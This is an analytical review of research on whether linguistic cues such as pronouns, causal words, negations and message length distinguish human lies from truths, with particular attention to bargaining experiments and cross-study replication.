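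Motivation also affected the use of causal words. Motivated liars cut them from 1.44% of their words when truthful to 0.86% when lying, or about one fewer "because" in 150 words, while unmotivated liars did not. Motivated liars were also harder to catch, with partners detecting 43% of their lies, compared with 56% for unmotivated liars. None of the word categories correlated significantly with whether partners detected the lie, so these results don't show that motivated liars fooled people by choosing their words better.

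A formula using the categories that had differed classified 66.7% of the liars' messages correctly, though this was measured only in the chats used to choose the categories and set their weights. A formula based only on the partner's words did equally well. A buyer's messages might therefore contain as much evidence of a lie as the seller's, but Hancock and colleagues found no sign that partners could use it.

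### Arguing for the wrong answer in the desert

The Desert Survival Problem comes closer to persuasion than a chat about a recent mistake does. Participants imagine that their plane has crashed in a desert and rank the salvaged items by usefulness. Some then have to argue for a ranking they don't believe in. Lina Zhou, Burgoon and others ran a version by email in 2004, comparing 14 truthful participants with 16 deceptive ones. According to Hancock and colleagues, the deceivers wrote significantly more. Zhou's team thought the deceivers might have used the time that email allows to plan and edit, and added reasons and arguments because nobody could check an opinion.

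Connell repeated the task with 138 students at Virginia Tech, 68 of whom wrote an essay defending their own ranking and 70 an essay defending the reverse. The students were told that the most persuasive essay would win a $50 gift card, although Connell gave it to whoever wrote the most words. Nobody replied to the essays, so the deceivers had no reactions to adapt to.

According to the thesis's abstract, deceivers used more words, but its results don't support this. Deceptive essays averaged 557 words and truthful ones 530, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.50). Causal words made up similar shares of both, at 3.07% of deceptive essays and 2.92% of truthful ones. Only two of the 15 cues differed significantly. Deceivers wrote shorter sentences (19.7 words against 22.5) and used fewer first-person words (0.58% against 1.38%, or about three per essay against seven).

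The pronoun result is one of the clearer ones for this cue, but it has the same weakness as Newman and colleagues' abortion essays. The deceivers were also defending a view they didn't hold, which could explain why they used "I" less, even if lying itself had no effect.

The lack of a difference in causal words between deceivers and truth-tellers may be more informative about justifications. Both groups were trying to persuade, and both used causal words about three times as often as the students in the chat study, where the rate was around 1%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of LIWC and essays differ from chat in other ways, but the kind of text seems to have affected the use of causal words far more than lying did. Among the 63 longest essays, whose length Connell took as a sign of greater motivation, deceivers used somewhat more causal words than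 truth-tellers (3.02% against 2.61%, p = 0.09), the opposite of what Hancock and colleagues' motivated liars did. Connell chose this subset after seeing the main results, so the evidence is weak, but it does not support the idea that motivated liars generally avoid giving reasons.

Connell's review of earlier studies also found that liars mostly used fewer words than truth-tellers in speech and more when typing, with a Chinese-language chat study as an exception. Connell suggests that people who can type in private have time to plan and feel less afraid. This explanation only partly supports the strategic view, because the idea that speaking face to face makes liars anxious comes from the involuntary view.

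### Spies on a hiring committee

*Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* (Dunbar, Burgoon and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which members of imaginary hiring committees, like buyers and sellers, argued for an outcome that suited them. The 109 participants met by video call in 22 groups, all but one with five members. Everyone read the applicants' résumés. Each member then presented notes from one applicant's interview, and the group had five minutes to discuss whom to hire. Two members of each group were spies, who received notes on the weakest applicants and were allowed to embellish them. Each spy earned $5 if the group hired either of these applicants. The other members earned $5 if the group chose one of the best.

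The spies won in half of the groups. Dunbar and colleagues transcribed the conversations and used a text analysis program called SPLICE to measure six features, including the number of words, the share of hedging words and the use of "we". Spies talked about as much as the others. The only feature that differed was complexity, which combines measures such as long words, conjunctions and sentence length (p = 0.03). If the six features were independent and spies did not differ from the others on any of them, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be about one in four.

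The spies' language was also more complex, whereas most deception researchers expect deceptive language to be simpler. Dunbar and colleagues suggest that the spies either had time to prepare, because they knew from the start which applicant they would support, or used complicated language to hide that applicant's weaknesses. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

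A classifier trained on 17 groups and tested on the other five reached at most 63.6% accuracy across all the combinations of features the researchers tried. Since 60% of the participants were honest, calling everyone honest would have scored nearly as well. Dunbar and colleagues concluded that language style is of very little use for spotting this kind of spy. The honest members ended up trusting the spies a little less than they trusted each other (3.67 against 3.92 on a five-point scale), but not in the groups where the spies won. They could also see and hear the spies, so the lower trust may have had nothing to do with wording.

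The researchers found something more like strategy in the order in which people spoke. In 18 groups, they counted 172 points where someone disagreed about an applicant or switched to another one. Spies made 63 of these moves, or 37%, which is close to their 40% share of nearly every group. The counts therefore give little support to the researchers' description of the spies as passive, waiting for others to raise the weak applicant and then agreeing. A spy made the first move towards a weak applicant in seven of the eight groups where the spies failed, while an honest member did so in four of the ten groups where they succeeded. Waiting may have helped, or groups with an honest member who already liked the weak applicant may have been easier to win over.

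### What would count against the strategic view

In an earlier experiment by the same research group, which used the game Resistance, spies spoke less than honest players. Dunbar and colleagues explain that those spies could stay quiet and deceive only when necessary, while spies in the hiring experiment had to speak up for an applicant. The explanation is sensible, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. If deceivers speak less because they are hiding and more because they are persuading, no word count on its own could be evidence against the idea that they are being strategic.

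Buller and Burgoon answer that the theory makes claims about how deceivers behave in a conversation, and that these claims could turn out to be false. They tested it with an experiment in which one person interviewed another who was either lying or telling the truth. Beforehand, they predicted that liars would be vaguer, more distant and more nervous, and that their behavior would change during the interview as they worked on their performance. The liars were indeed vaguer and more reticent, and how relaxed and pleasant they were changed over time in ways that the researchers thought fitted the theory. If the liars had behaved the same way throughout, that would have counted against it.

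Some predictions have failed. Burgoon and Buller report that in an earlier experiment by Buller, liars did not show the friendly, image-enhancing behaviour he expected. Hancock and colleagues predicted from the theory that liars would ask more questions to draw their partners in, but the liars did not ask more. These failures show that researchers can test particular predictions, but supporters have kept the general idea, which allows for liars who withdraw as well as liars who engage.

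The third row of the table, on doubt, should separate the views best, but the evidence is thin. Burgoon and Buller treated the effect of suspicion as an open question because earlier findings conflicted. In one older study, deceivers worked harder to seem credible when the interviewer was suspicious, while honest people did so when the interviewer was supportive. In later studies, both liars and truth-tellers became more guarded under suspicion. In a companion paper, also titled *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues reported that participants noticed suspicion when it was present. A buyer who openly doubts the seller's story may therefore make an honest seller sound stiff. However, this work dealt largely with behaviour in spoken interviews, not written messages.

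A stricter test would predict in advance when deceivers should add reasons and when they should hold back. For example, some sellers could be told that the buyer can look up what they paid, and others that the buyer can't. If liars choose their justifications strategically, they should give more of them when the buyer can't check, and this difference should be larger than among honest sellers. None of the chat, desert-task or hiring-committee experiments varied whether claims could be checked. Hancock and colleagues also explain their results in conflicting ways. They suggest that liars wrote more because their topics were safe from checking, yet they attribute the missing causal words in the same chats to the danger of contradiction. The hidden-sum bargaining game suits this test better, because the receiver can't check the total and the sender has a specific offer to justify.

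## The view that word counts say almost nothing about honesty

Supporters of the involuntary and strategic views both expect lying to change a speaker's wording. Sceptics reply that most of a liar's message is usually true and that honest people want to be believed too. They add that the differences researchers have found are small and often come from how the researchers collected the texts.

### Why a lie might leave no mark

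Much of the reasoning for this view comes from the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014). He holds that people presume others are honest until something gives them a reason to doubt it. This usually works, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. On his account, liars and honest people want much the same things, and people lie when the truth would stop them getting what they want. Levine therefore puts little trust in the impression a speaker makes. He thinks people catch most lies through evidence or a confession, often long afterwards.

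An honest bicycle seller has as much reason as a lying one to argue for a price of 850. If an experimenter compares liars who are trying to persuade with truth-tellers who are not, any difference in wording may come from the persuading rather than the lying.

A lie is also usually a small part of a message. Suppose that 10 of the 100 words in a seller's message belong to a lie, and that lying lowers the rate of first-person words in those ten from 8% to 4%. The rate for the whole message drops only to 7.6%. With the standard deviation of 5 percentage points assumed earlier, the effect size is 0.08, and a reader who used the cue would be right about 52 times in 100. Scoring each sentence separately would avoid this dilution, but a ten-word sentence is far too short to give a reliable percentage.

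These arguments give reasons to expect weak cues. How weak they are is a matter for measurement.

### What 44 studies add up to

Hauch's doctoral thesis at the University of Giessen, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (2015), combined 44 studies that used computer programs to count features of true and false accounts. Hauch and three co-authors published the same analysis as a journal article, *Are computers effective lie detectors?* The studies date from 2002 to early 2012 and cover 79 cues, 3,780 speakers and writers, and 11,680 accounts, nearly all in English. The effect size, g, is positive for cues that were more common in truths and negative for cues that were more common in lies.

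The studies yielded 1,093 effect sizes, whose absolute values had an average of 0.26 and a median of 0.19. Hauch treats 0.26 as an upper limit, the average researchers would have found if every cue had moved in the predicted direction.

Even this ceiling is partly due to chance. Half of the studies had 103 accounts or fewer. With 103 accounts split evenly between truths and lies, a cue unrelated to honesty would still produce a g that differs from zero by about 0.16 on average. So a good part of the 0.26 could have appeared even if none of the cues worked.

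The 54% given earlier for a g of 0.2 comes from a general formula. With bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of truths and lies, the midpoint between the two averages lies g/2 standard deviations from each. The share of messages on the correct side of it is then

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. For g = 0.14, this is Φ(0.07), or about 53%. For g = 0.26, it is Φ(0.13), or about 55%.

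The table applies the formula to the cues that matter most here.

| Cue | Average g | More common in | Correct using this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive words | 0.24 | Truths | 55% |
| Number of words | 0.24 | Truths | 55% |
| All first-person words ("I" and "we" together) | 0.14 | Truths | 53% |
| "I", "me" and "my" only | −0.06 | No reliable difference | – |
| Second-person words | −0.10 | Lies | 52% |
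| Third-person words | −0.10 | Lies | 52% |
| Negations | −0.15 | Lies | 53% |
| Causal words | −0.07 | No reliable difference | – |

The figure of 0.14 for first-person words excludes one study, by Brunet, in which liars used these words far more than truth-tellers did (g = −1.63). The popular version of the cue, "I" on its own, did not separate lies from truths. The two rows come from overlapping but different sets of studies, because some researchers counted "I" separately and others combined it with "we".

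Causal words did not distinguish lies from truths either, though this is weak evidence about justifications. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were slightly more common in truths (g = 0.13), contrary to Hauch's prediction that liars would sound less certain. This may be because liars avoid admitting doubt.

Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 messages are lies, and a buyer flags the messages with a low rate of first-person words. With g = 0.14, the buyer would flag about 158 lies and 330 honest messages. Only 32% of the flagged messages would be lies, compared with 30% if the buyer flagged messages at random.

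A program could combine several weak cues. If the cues were independent, their combined effect size would be the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes. The six cues in the table with a reliable difference would then together give a g of about 0.42 and an accuracy of about 58%, the same accuracy that the formulas of Newman and colleagues averaged on unseen samples. Real cues overlap, so the gain would probably be smaller, and it also depends on every cue pointing the same way in the new setting as it did in the old ones.

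### Where the cues change direction

In Hauch's results, the link between a word count and lying often differs from study to study. For "I", about 92% of the variation among the 22 results was beyond what chance would produce. Some studies found that liars used "I" much less and others that they used it much more, so the average can be near zero even though the studies disagree.

Part of it is related to how the speaker and listener communicated. The table gives g for "I" and for word count, with the number of studies in brackets.

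| Setting | "I", "me" and "my" | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction, such as an essay | −0.22 (9) | 0.14 (13) |
| Typed exchange by computer | −0.04 (2) | −0.41 (5) |
| Interview | 0.01 (7) | 0.35 (16) |
| Two-way conversation in person | 0.34 (3) | 0.69 (3) |

Liars said "I" less and spoke less in person, but used "I" more when nobody was replying. In typed exchanges, the setting closest to bargaining by chat or email, they wrote more words than truth-tellers, as Hancock and colleagues found. Only two studies measured "I" in typed exchanges, and the margin of error runs from −0.33 to 0.24, so the average doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

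Typing weakened other cues too. In handwritten accounts, negations were much more common in lies (g = −0.60), but in typed ones there was no reliable difference (0.06). Negative emotion words followed a similar pattern. Hauch suggests that people who type can edit their words before anyone sees them.

The link between first-person words and honesty also depends on the topic. When people gave opinions, first-person words as a whole were more common in truths (g = 0.31). When people described their own experiences, these words were slightly more common in lies, though the difference was within the margin of error (g = −0.11). A seller's message can contain both an experience ("I paid 900 for it") and an opinion ("I think it's a great bike"), so one pronoun count may mix sentences in which pronouns relate to honesty differently.

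The results for emotion are the most confusing. The word "I" was more common in lies about neutral events (−0.25) and in truths about negative ones (0.27). For all first-person words together, the pattern reversed (0.22 for neutral events and −0.13 for negative ones). Hauch's explanation is that people lying about wrongdoing replace "I" with "we" to spread the blame. That is plausible for negative events but doesn't explain the neutral ones. The difference may come mainly from which studies reported which measure.

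Hauch expected highly motivated liars to control their words better and so leave weaker cues. The results for length fit this, since the difference between truths and lies was 0.47 when speakers had no special motivation and 0.18 when they were highly motivated. But in two studies of highly motivated speakers, negative emotion words were far more common in lies than in truths (−1.03), compared with −0.20 for unmotivated speakers and no difference for moderately motivated ones. Hauch warns against reading much into so few studies. Negotiators have something to gain, so they should most resemble the highly motivated speakers, the group with the least evidence.

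Even the choice of program affected the results. Across 17 studies that used LIWC, negations were about equally common in lies and truths (0.05). In three studies that used other general-purpose programs, the gap was −0.82, which brought the average to −0.15.

### Small studies and missing results

The psychologist Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that the reported effects are probably too large. He examined published research on cues to deception and simulated how such a literature builds up. He concluded that small studies, few estimates per cue and a preference for publishing positive results could have greatly inflated many effect sizes, so nobody can tell which are real.

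Suppose the true g for first-person words is 0.14 and a researcher compares 50 lies with 50 truths. The measured g has to be at least about 0.4 to pass the usual test of significance. The study has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching that threshold, and if it does, it will overstate the effect nearly threefold. If journals mainly publish significant results, the cue will look strong to readers. The researcher would need about 800 lies and 800 truths to have an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.14.

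Hauch looked for publication bias and found mixed signs. Larger studies tended to report slightly smaller effects, as Luke's argument predicts. Published and unpublished studies differed reliably on 12 cues, but the unpublished studies had the larger effects on seven of them. Hauch concluded that publication bias was unlikely to threaten the results.

But these checks can cover only the data that researchers report, and here the reporting was poor. Hauch excluded more than 50 studies, most of them because they did not give enough statistics, and seven of the remaining 44 reported only their significant cues. Luke's criticism therefore seems to apply to this literature, even though the comparison with unpublished work came out well.

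### Persuading a reader about camels

One way around these problems is to collect many new texts and ask honest writers, as well as deceptive ones, to persuade. Velutharambath and colleagues did this in the study introduced earlier and called their three collections of texts DEFABEL.

The researchers started with 50 questions on which many people hold mistaken beliefs. They drew a claim from each, asked online participants how far they agreed with it, and kept the 30 claims that divided people most. In the first collection, German participants wrote texts to convince a reader of a claim, for instance that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. Afterwards, participants said whether they believed the claim, and the researchers labelled the text deceptive if they did not. This produced 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive.

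But people who argue for a claim sometimes come to believe it, which could make the labels wrong. For the other two collections, one German and one English, the researchers therefore asked about beliefs first. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing claims, picked the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave a reason for it. They then wrote one text supporting that claim and one supporting its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments, though everyone received it, and said that other people would judge the texts in a public forum. The collections contain 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive.

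Two of the English texts show how hard the task is. Both argue, falsely, that camels store water in their humps. One writer calls the idea that the humps hold fat a misconception, while the other accepts it and says that they hold water as well. Only the second writer believed the claim about water. A fact-checker would mark both texts wrong, and a pronoun count would find no first-person words in either.

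Velutharambath and colleagues calculated the correlation between each cue and honesty, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the cue goes with truth. After correcting for the large number of cues tested, they found no significant correlations in any of the three collections. The correlations were between −0.04 and 0 for "I" and between −0.03 and 0.07 for causal words.

A nonsignificant result may only mean that a study was too small, but here the margins of error are narrow enough to suggest that even the modest average effects from earlier studies are absent in this kind of writing. Hauch's average for first-person words, a g of 0.14, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. The upper limits for "I" and "we" together in the three collections were 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06. For exclusive words, Hauch's g of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, and the upper limits were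 0.07 or less.

Length came closest to a consistent pattern. Deceptive texts were slightly longer in all three collections, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.09, as the strategic view predicts for claims a reader can't easily check. But the strongest of these correlations corresponds to a g of about −0.18, or 54% accuracy, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

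The researchers also trained classifiers on part of each collection and tested them on topics the classifiers had not seen. Some used the counted cues, and others were language models, which learn from the whole text. On the English DEFABEL texts, they were right 47% to 53% of the time. The same types of classifier were right 71% to 78% of the time on unseen topics when trained on DecOp, an earlier collection in which people gave their real opinion on subjects such as abortion and also argued against it.

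The researchers also gave the texts to large language models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with various instructions and examples. Apart from one instruction that led a model to call every text deceptive, scores on the DEFABEL texts were close to chance. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weaker evidence about newer systems.

Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the demand to persuade removed the cues, since everyone was building a careful argument. They write that "the liar and the debater may be linguistically indistinguishable". The comparison with DecOp fits this explanation, because honest writers there used "I" considerably more often (a correlation of 0.30) and used more words such as "think" and "know" (0.25). People may write "I think" less when they argue for someone else's opinion than when they give their own. The abortion statements collected by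 Newman and colleagues had the same weakness. But DEFABEL differed from DecOp in its subject matter as well as its instructions, so the comparison can't show which difference made the cues disappear.

DEFABEL differs from a negotiation in ways that could hide a real effect. Its writers argued on request about subjects that hardly affected them, and nobody wrote back. A seller who hides a price is concealing something he remembers, and may lose the sale if the buyer finds out. Velutharambath and colleagues limit their conclusions to low-stakes writing and accept that another design or set of cues might have given a different result. They also removed texts that seemed machine-generated, but may have missed some.

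### Testing a cue on someone else's texts

If lying itself changes wording, a rule learned from one collection of lies should work on another. To test this, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) put 14 English collections into a common format in *UNIDECOR*. The collections contain about 164,000 texts and include hotel and book reviews, opinions on controversial topics, interviews, court testimony and games that reward lying.

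No cue was consistent across the 14 collections. In eight of them, more frequent use of "I" was linked to deception, the opposite of what the distancing explanation predicts. The reversal was strongest in a set of hotel reviews, where the fake ones used "I" more (a correlation of −0.33). A buyer applying the rule learned from opinion essays, that liars use "I" less, would have trusted the fake reviews.

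Velutharambath and Klinger then trained a language model on each collection and tested it on all the others. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models did worse on other collections than on their own, though the drop was smaller between similar collections. A model trained on the hotel reviews scored 0.76 on another set of reviews, but a model trained on that set scored only 0.66 on the hotel reviews. For messages from the negotiation game Diplomacy, of which about 5% were lies, accuracy was 95% but F1 was 0. A model can get this result by labeling every message honest.

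A model can also do well on these collections without detecting lies. For the hotel reviews, researchers copied the honest texts from travel websites and paid people online to write the fakes. A classifier could separate the two from the habits of paid writers, or from the lack of detail in reviews by people who had never seen the hotel, and it would then be telling apart two groups of writers. According to Velutharambath and Klinger, only a few researchers obtained truths and lies by the same procedure. The high scores aren't necessarily spurious, but a score from one collection can't show on its own that the model has learned anything about lying.

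Word counts are even harder to interpret across languages and cultures. Hauch describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2011) in which North African participants used first-person pronouns most when they lied, while white British participants used them most when they told the truth. Citing later work, Velutharambath and colleagues report that liars tend to use fewer first-person pronouns in individualistic cultures and more in collectivistic ones, where they may refer to themselves to keep relations harmonious. The two summaries draw on work by some of the same researchers, so they are not fully independent.

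Grammar also makes word counts harder to interpret. In Spanish or Italian, the verb often shows who is acting, so a speaker can leave out "I". People telling the truth in a second language tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts, which can look like deception. An English buyer who applied the usual cues to an Italian supplier's emails might therefore mistake ordinary second-language English for evasion. Some findings do carry over between languages. In the DecOp corpus, signs of mental effort followed similar trends in English and Italian, though both sets of texts came from the same task.

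### The reply that cues depend on the situation

David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock accept that no cue works everywhere but reject the conclusion that wording reveals nothing about honesty. In their framework, Contextual Organization of Language and Deception, the effect of lying on wording depends on the speaker's psychological state and goals and on the conventions of the type of text. For example, saying "I" helps a fake reviewer seem to have stayed at the hotel, while a student arguing against their own view has no such need. On this account, researchers should expect opposite results in reviews and essays, and averaging them hides two real effects.

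Some of the evidence supports this reply. Hauch's results for "I" vary far too much to be noise around a single small effect. In both DecOp and an earlier collection of opinions from the United States and India, which different researchers gathered with a similar task, honest texts were longer and contained more uses of "I". Hauch also concluded that liars and truth-tellers seem to use different words in particular contexts, but was "rather skeptical" that computers are effective lie detectors.

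The reply makes the cues harder to use. If the meaning of "I" depends on the situation, then a general rule such as "liars avoid 'I'" is wrong, and a reader has to know whether fewer uses of "I" suggest lying or honesty in that situation. To learn this, the reader needs many messages from the same kind of exchange, already sorted into lies and truths. A company with years of audited sales correspondence might have them, but someone buying a used bicycle does not.

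It is also easy to explain a result by its context once the result is known. Predicting the direction for a given context in advance is a firmer test, and Hauch's predictions had limited success. Hauch expected liars to distance themselves most when they described their own experiences, because they would be more personally involved. But liars used fewer first-person words when they gave opinions, not when they described experiences. Hauch's prediction that strong motivation would shrink the cues held for only two of them.

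The useful evidence on bargaining would come from experiments in which people negotiate over something they want and choose for themselves whether to lie. The experiments would also need an honest group that faces the same offers and has the same need to persuade. A cue specific to negotiation should appear in these experiments and again when other researchers repeat them.

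## Do liars in bargaining experiments use different pronouns and justifications?

The hidden-sum game meets most of these requirements. Lyn Van Swol of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Michael Braun and their co-workers have used it repeatedly to compare the wording of lies, omissions and truths. The honest senders are not perfectly comparable to the liars, because someone who openly offers half has less persuading to do than someone who offers a third and pretends it is half. But the game stayed much the same across experiments, so the series is a good test of whether cues replicate.

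### The Pinocchio effect and its seven liars

In an experiment by Van Swol, Braun and Malhotra (2012), 102 senders divided either $5 or $30, some with a friend and others with a stranger. Of these, 69 were truthful, 26 misled the receiver by omission and only 7 lied outright. The amount made no detectable difference to how many senders told the truth, left out the total or lied. In *Omission Lies*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2025) note how few false statements the experiment produced. They explain that people tend to prefer omissions because the speaker has nothing to invent or remember, and can claim to have forgotten if someone finds out.

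The researchers analyzed the conversations with LIWC and with Coh-Metrix, which measures features such as word concreteness, vocabulary variety and the number of words before the main verb. Liars generally used more words than the other senders, which the researchers called the Pinocchio effect. Third-person pronouns, numbers and swear words also made up a larger share of their words. Senders who misled by omission used fewer words and a smaller share of causal words. Deceptive senders did not use first-person pronouns less often, contrary to the distancing explanation. The Coh-Metrix measures gave mixed support to the idea that lying takes more mental effort.

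Seven liars are too few to support firm conclusions. In a comparison of 7 people with 69, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, so only a gap at least that large will be significant. The average gap in word count in Hauch's review was 0.24. If the true gap were 0.41, Hauch's figure for typed exchanges, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in six. One talkative person can also change the result. If six liars used 60 words each and the seventh used 200, the liars' average would be 80.

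The researchers tested at least a dozen cues. If the cues were independent and unrelated to deception, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 46%. Several were significant, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, but it may explain some, and the others are probably weaker than they looked. The swearing result is especially doubtful. The difference in swearing between friends and strangers depended on whether the sender was lying, leaving something out or telling the truth, but there were only seven liars, so either the friends or the strangers among them numbered three or fewer.

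Even a cue with an effect size of 0.8 would not have helped the receivers much. With a cutoff halfway between the averages for liars and other senders, they would have caught about 5 of the 7 liars and wrongly flagged about 33 of the other 95 senders, so only about one in eight flagged senders would have been a liar.

The content of the lies may also explain some of the cues. An outright lie in this game is nearly always a false statement of the total, such as "They gave me 4, so here's half," which includes a number and a third-person pronoun for the experimenters. A sender who leaves out the total, as in "Here's 2 dollars for you," uses fewer words. Liars might therefore use more third-person pronouns simply because they have to mention the people who supplied the money. But an honest sender who names the total would probably also use a number and "they," so this can't be the whole explanation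 unless many honest senders said little about where the money came from.

Honest senders whose partners were suspicious did not differ significantly from liars in how much they said. With only seven liars, this is weak evidence that the two groups were alike, but it is a reason not to treat length as a sign of lying. Senders with suspicious partners also used more negative emotion words and swore more. A buyer who openly doubts a seller may therefore get long, irritable answers that seem to confirm the doubt. In a companion paper using the same method, Van Swol and colleagues reported that senders deceived strangers more often than friends and that receivers suspected strangers more, so suspicion and deception tended to occur in the same pairs.

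### The same game again

Van Swol and Braun's 2014 experiment had about 150 pairs, and the sender in each pair had 6 dollars to divide. Senders deceived the receiver in about a third of the conversations, by lying or by omission. They used first-person pronouns less often in both lies and omissions than in truths, the classic distancing result that the 2012 experiment did not find. Only the omissions were longer than the truths, whereas in 2012 the omissions were shorter and the lies were longer.

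The reversal for omissions is stronger evidence against a stable cue than the reversal for lies. The 2012 comparison for omissions had 26 omitters, while the one for lies had only 7 liars. The omission comparison therefore needed a gap of only about 0.46 standard deviations to reach significance, and one unusual person could affect it much less. Its result still did not replicate when the same researchers ran a similar game.

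Besides distancing, the drop in first-person words could also come from leaving out the total, since the sentence that states it is the one most likely to begin with "I". In "I got 6 and I'd like to keep 4", two of the nine words (22%) refer to the speaker, while "Here's 2 dollars for you" has no first-person words. However, this should also have lowered the first-person score of the 26 omitters in 2012, and the researchers found no drop there, though they could have missed a modest one in a group of that size.

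In Braun and Van Swol's 2016 experiment, senders were explicitly asked to convince the receiver to accept a share of a small amount of money. Thirty percent of the senders lied. The word counts of liars and truthful senders were almost the same, except that liars used more negations.

The table compares the three experiments. A dash means that the researchers did not list a result for that cue among their findings.

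| Cue | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | More in lies, fewer in omissions | More in omissions only | No reliable difference |
| First-person pronouns | No drop | Fewer in lies and omissions | No reliable difference |
| Third-person pronouns | More in lies | – | No reliable difference |
| Causal words | Fewer in omissions | – | No reliable difference |
| Negations | – | – | More in lies |

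None of these cues differed between liars and honest senders in the same way in all three experiments. Small true effects and small samples would produce this pattern. Even the 2014 experiment, with perhaps 50 deceivers and 100 honest senders, could reliably detect only differences well over a third of a standard deviation, and most cues in Hauch's review showed smaller differences than that.

Markowitz and Hancock would probably look for an explanation in the context, which did change in some ways, including the sums and the relationships between players. But these were three rounds of one game, and largely the same people ran them with American students or similar participants. If such small changes can reverse a cue, a buyer has little hope of knowing which version applies to a particular seller.

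The negation result may also depend on what the receiver asks. If a receiver asks, "Did you get more than that?", a liar has to answer "No", while an honest sender who did get more can answer "Yes". In the text chats of the 2014 experiment, negations made up 1.9% of an average of 56 words, or about one per conversation, so a single extra "no" would roughly double a sender's score.

### The Pinocchio effect among politicians

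Braun and Van Swol later looked for the same cues in about 570 political statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated, roughly half of them as false. Some came from interactive settings such as debates, and others from prepared texts such as newspaper articles. Braun described the work in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Is it possible to detect when a politician is lying?*

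False statements contained more words and more negations than true ones in both settings. Deception had no general effect on the use of first-person or third-person pronouns, negative emotion words or swearing. The setting affected wording far more than honesty did. When answering questions, politicians used shorter sentences, simpler words, fewer causal words and more first-person pronouns.

This is the best support for the Pinocchio effect after 2012, and the result for negations matched the one from the 2016 game. But some of the false statements may have been sincere mistakes. Length is also hard to interpret, because fact-checkers choose which statements to rate and how much of each to quote. A false claim may need a longer quotation to show what is wrong with it.

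Braun thought politicians might give more details and promises when the truth is not on their side, and that excessive elaboration could be a clue. But he also said that the study had found no reliable word cues to lying, and that people vary too much in how they talk for something as simple as pronouns to work. Braun had helped to name the Pinocchio effect, so he was not a hostile critic of word cues.

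### Face to face and by text chat

Whether negotiators talk in person or in writing affects both their wording and the odds of catching a lie. In *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, Van Swol, Braun and Kolb (2015) randomly assigned pairs to play the hidden-sum game in person or by text chat. They appear to have used the same conversations as the 2014 analysis.

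Senders used an average of 96 words in person and 56 in chat, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. That is more than twice the average gap between lies and truths in Hauch's review. Negations were also more common in person, at 2.6% of words against 1.9% in chat. A buyer who compared a seller's emails with a face-to-face conversation would therefore see a large change in wording that had nothing to do with honesty.

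The format may also help explain the reversed result for omissions. Senders deceived equally often in both formats, but they showed a marginal tendency to mislead by omission in person and to lie outright in chat. If 60% of omissions and 40% of lies took place in person, and deception had no effect on length, omissions would average 80 words and lies 72, because people say more in person. This gap is small, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, and it would matter only if the main comparison did not control for format.

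Receivers caught more lies in chat than in person, although their truth bias was about the same. Senders whose manner seemed dishonest aroused more suspicion, but this only made receivers worse at recognising truths, and Van Swol and colleagues found that cues from a sender's manner did not help to detect deception. Text may have helped by removing these misleading cues. It may also have helped because more of the deception in chat was outright lying, and receivers can doubt a false total, whereas an omission gives them no claim to doubt.

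In a later experiment by the same group, senders "earned" 7 dollars and then told the receiver about the division in person or by chat. Most of them used deception, compared with about a third in the earlier games. Feeling that they had earned the money may have made them more willing to keep it, though the experiment did not compare earned money with money given freely. A receiver who believed everyone would have been right about two times in three in the 2014 game but less than half the time in this one, simply because more senders used deception.

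The researchers also asked participants whether they were good liars. Those who said yes communicated more in person than by chat when misleading by omission, as predicted, but not when making something up. Receivers were more likely to recognise truths told by people who said they were good liars than by those who said they were bad ones. Some people may come across as honest whether or not they are lying.

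### Guilt that left no trace in the words

Newman and colleagues had proposed that guilt or anxiety changes liars' words, but they hadn't measured how their liars felt. Van Swol and Braun also tested this idea in their experiments by comparing senders' emotions with their words. In 2014, they found no sign that negative emotion was related to negative emotion words, negations or pronouns. In 2016, liars felt more guilt than honest senders, but the researchers again found no connection between senders' emotions and their words.

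Liars reported feeling guilty, but their wording did not reflect it, which is evidence against a link between guilt and wording. If they had reported no guilt, a supporter of the involuntary view could have argued that a few dollars were too little to feel guilty about. Stronger guilt over a larger sum might still affect wording, and people don't always report their feelings accurately. The result also doesn't show whether mental effort affects wording, and the 2012 experiment measured that effort only indirectly.

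### What counted as a reason

To study justifications, the researchers transcribed the conversations, and student assistants sorted the senders' reasons into types. One type covered details about how the sender got the money, such as "They gave me 4 for filling in a questionnaire." Another covered claims that the offer was fair, such as "That's half each, so we both do well."

Some reasons are hard to classify. "They only gave me 4 for the questionnaire, and it took ages" could be one reason or two, and it could count as a detail about the money or as a claim to deserve a larger share. Another team might classify such reasons differently, so findings about justifications depend more on the researchers' judgment than findings about pronouns do.

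In their 2012 companion paper, Van Swol and colleagues reported that liars stated their offer more often and gave more supporting statements for it. This could account for part of the Pinocchio effect, since repeating and defending an offer both add words. In the 2014 paper, liars gave more justifications with details about how they had obtained the money. In the 2016 paper, they again used some types of justification more than honest senders. With several types to compare, chance might produce a difference in one or two, but the differences were in the same direction in all three papers, and no pronoun difference was as consistent.

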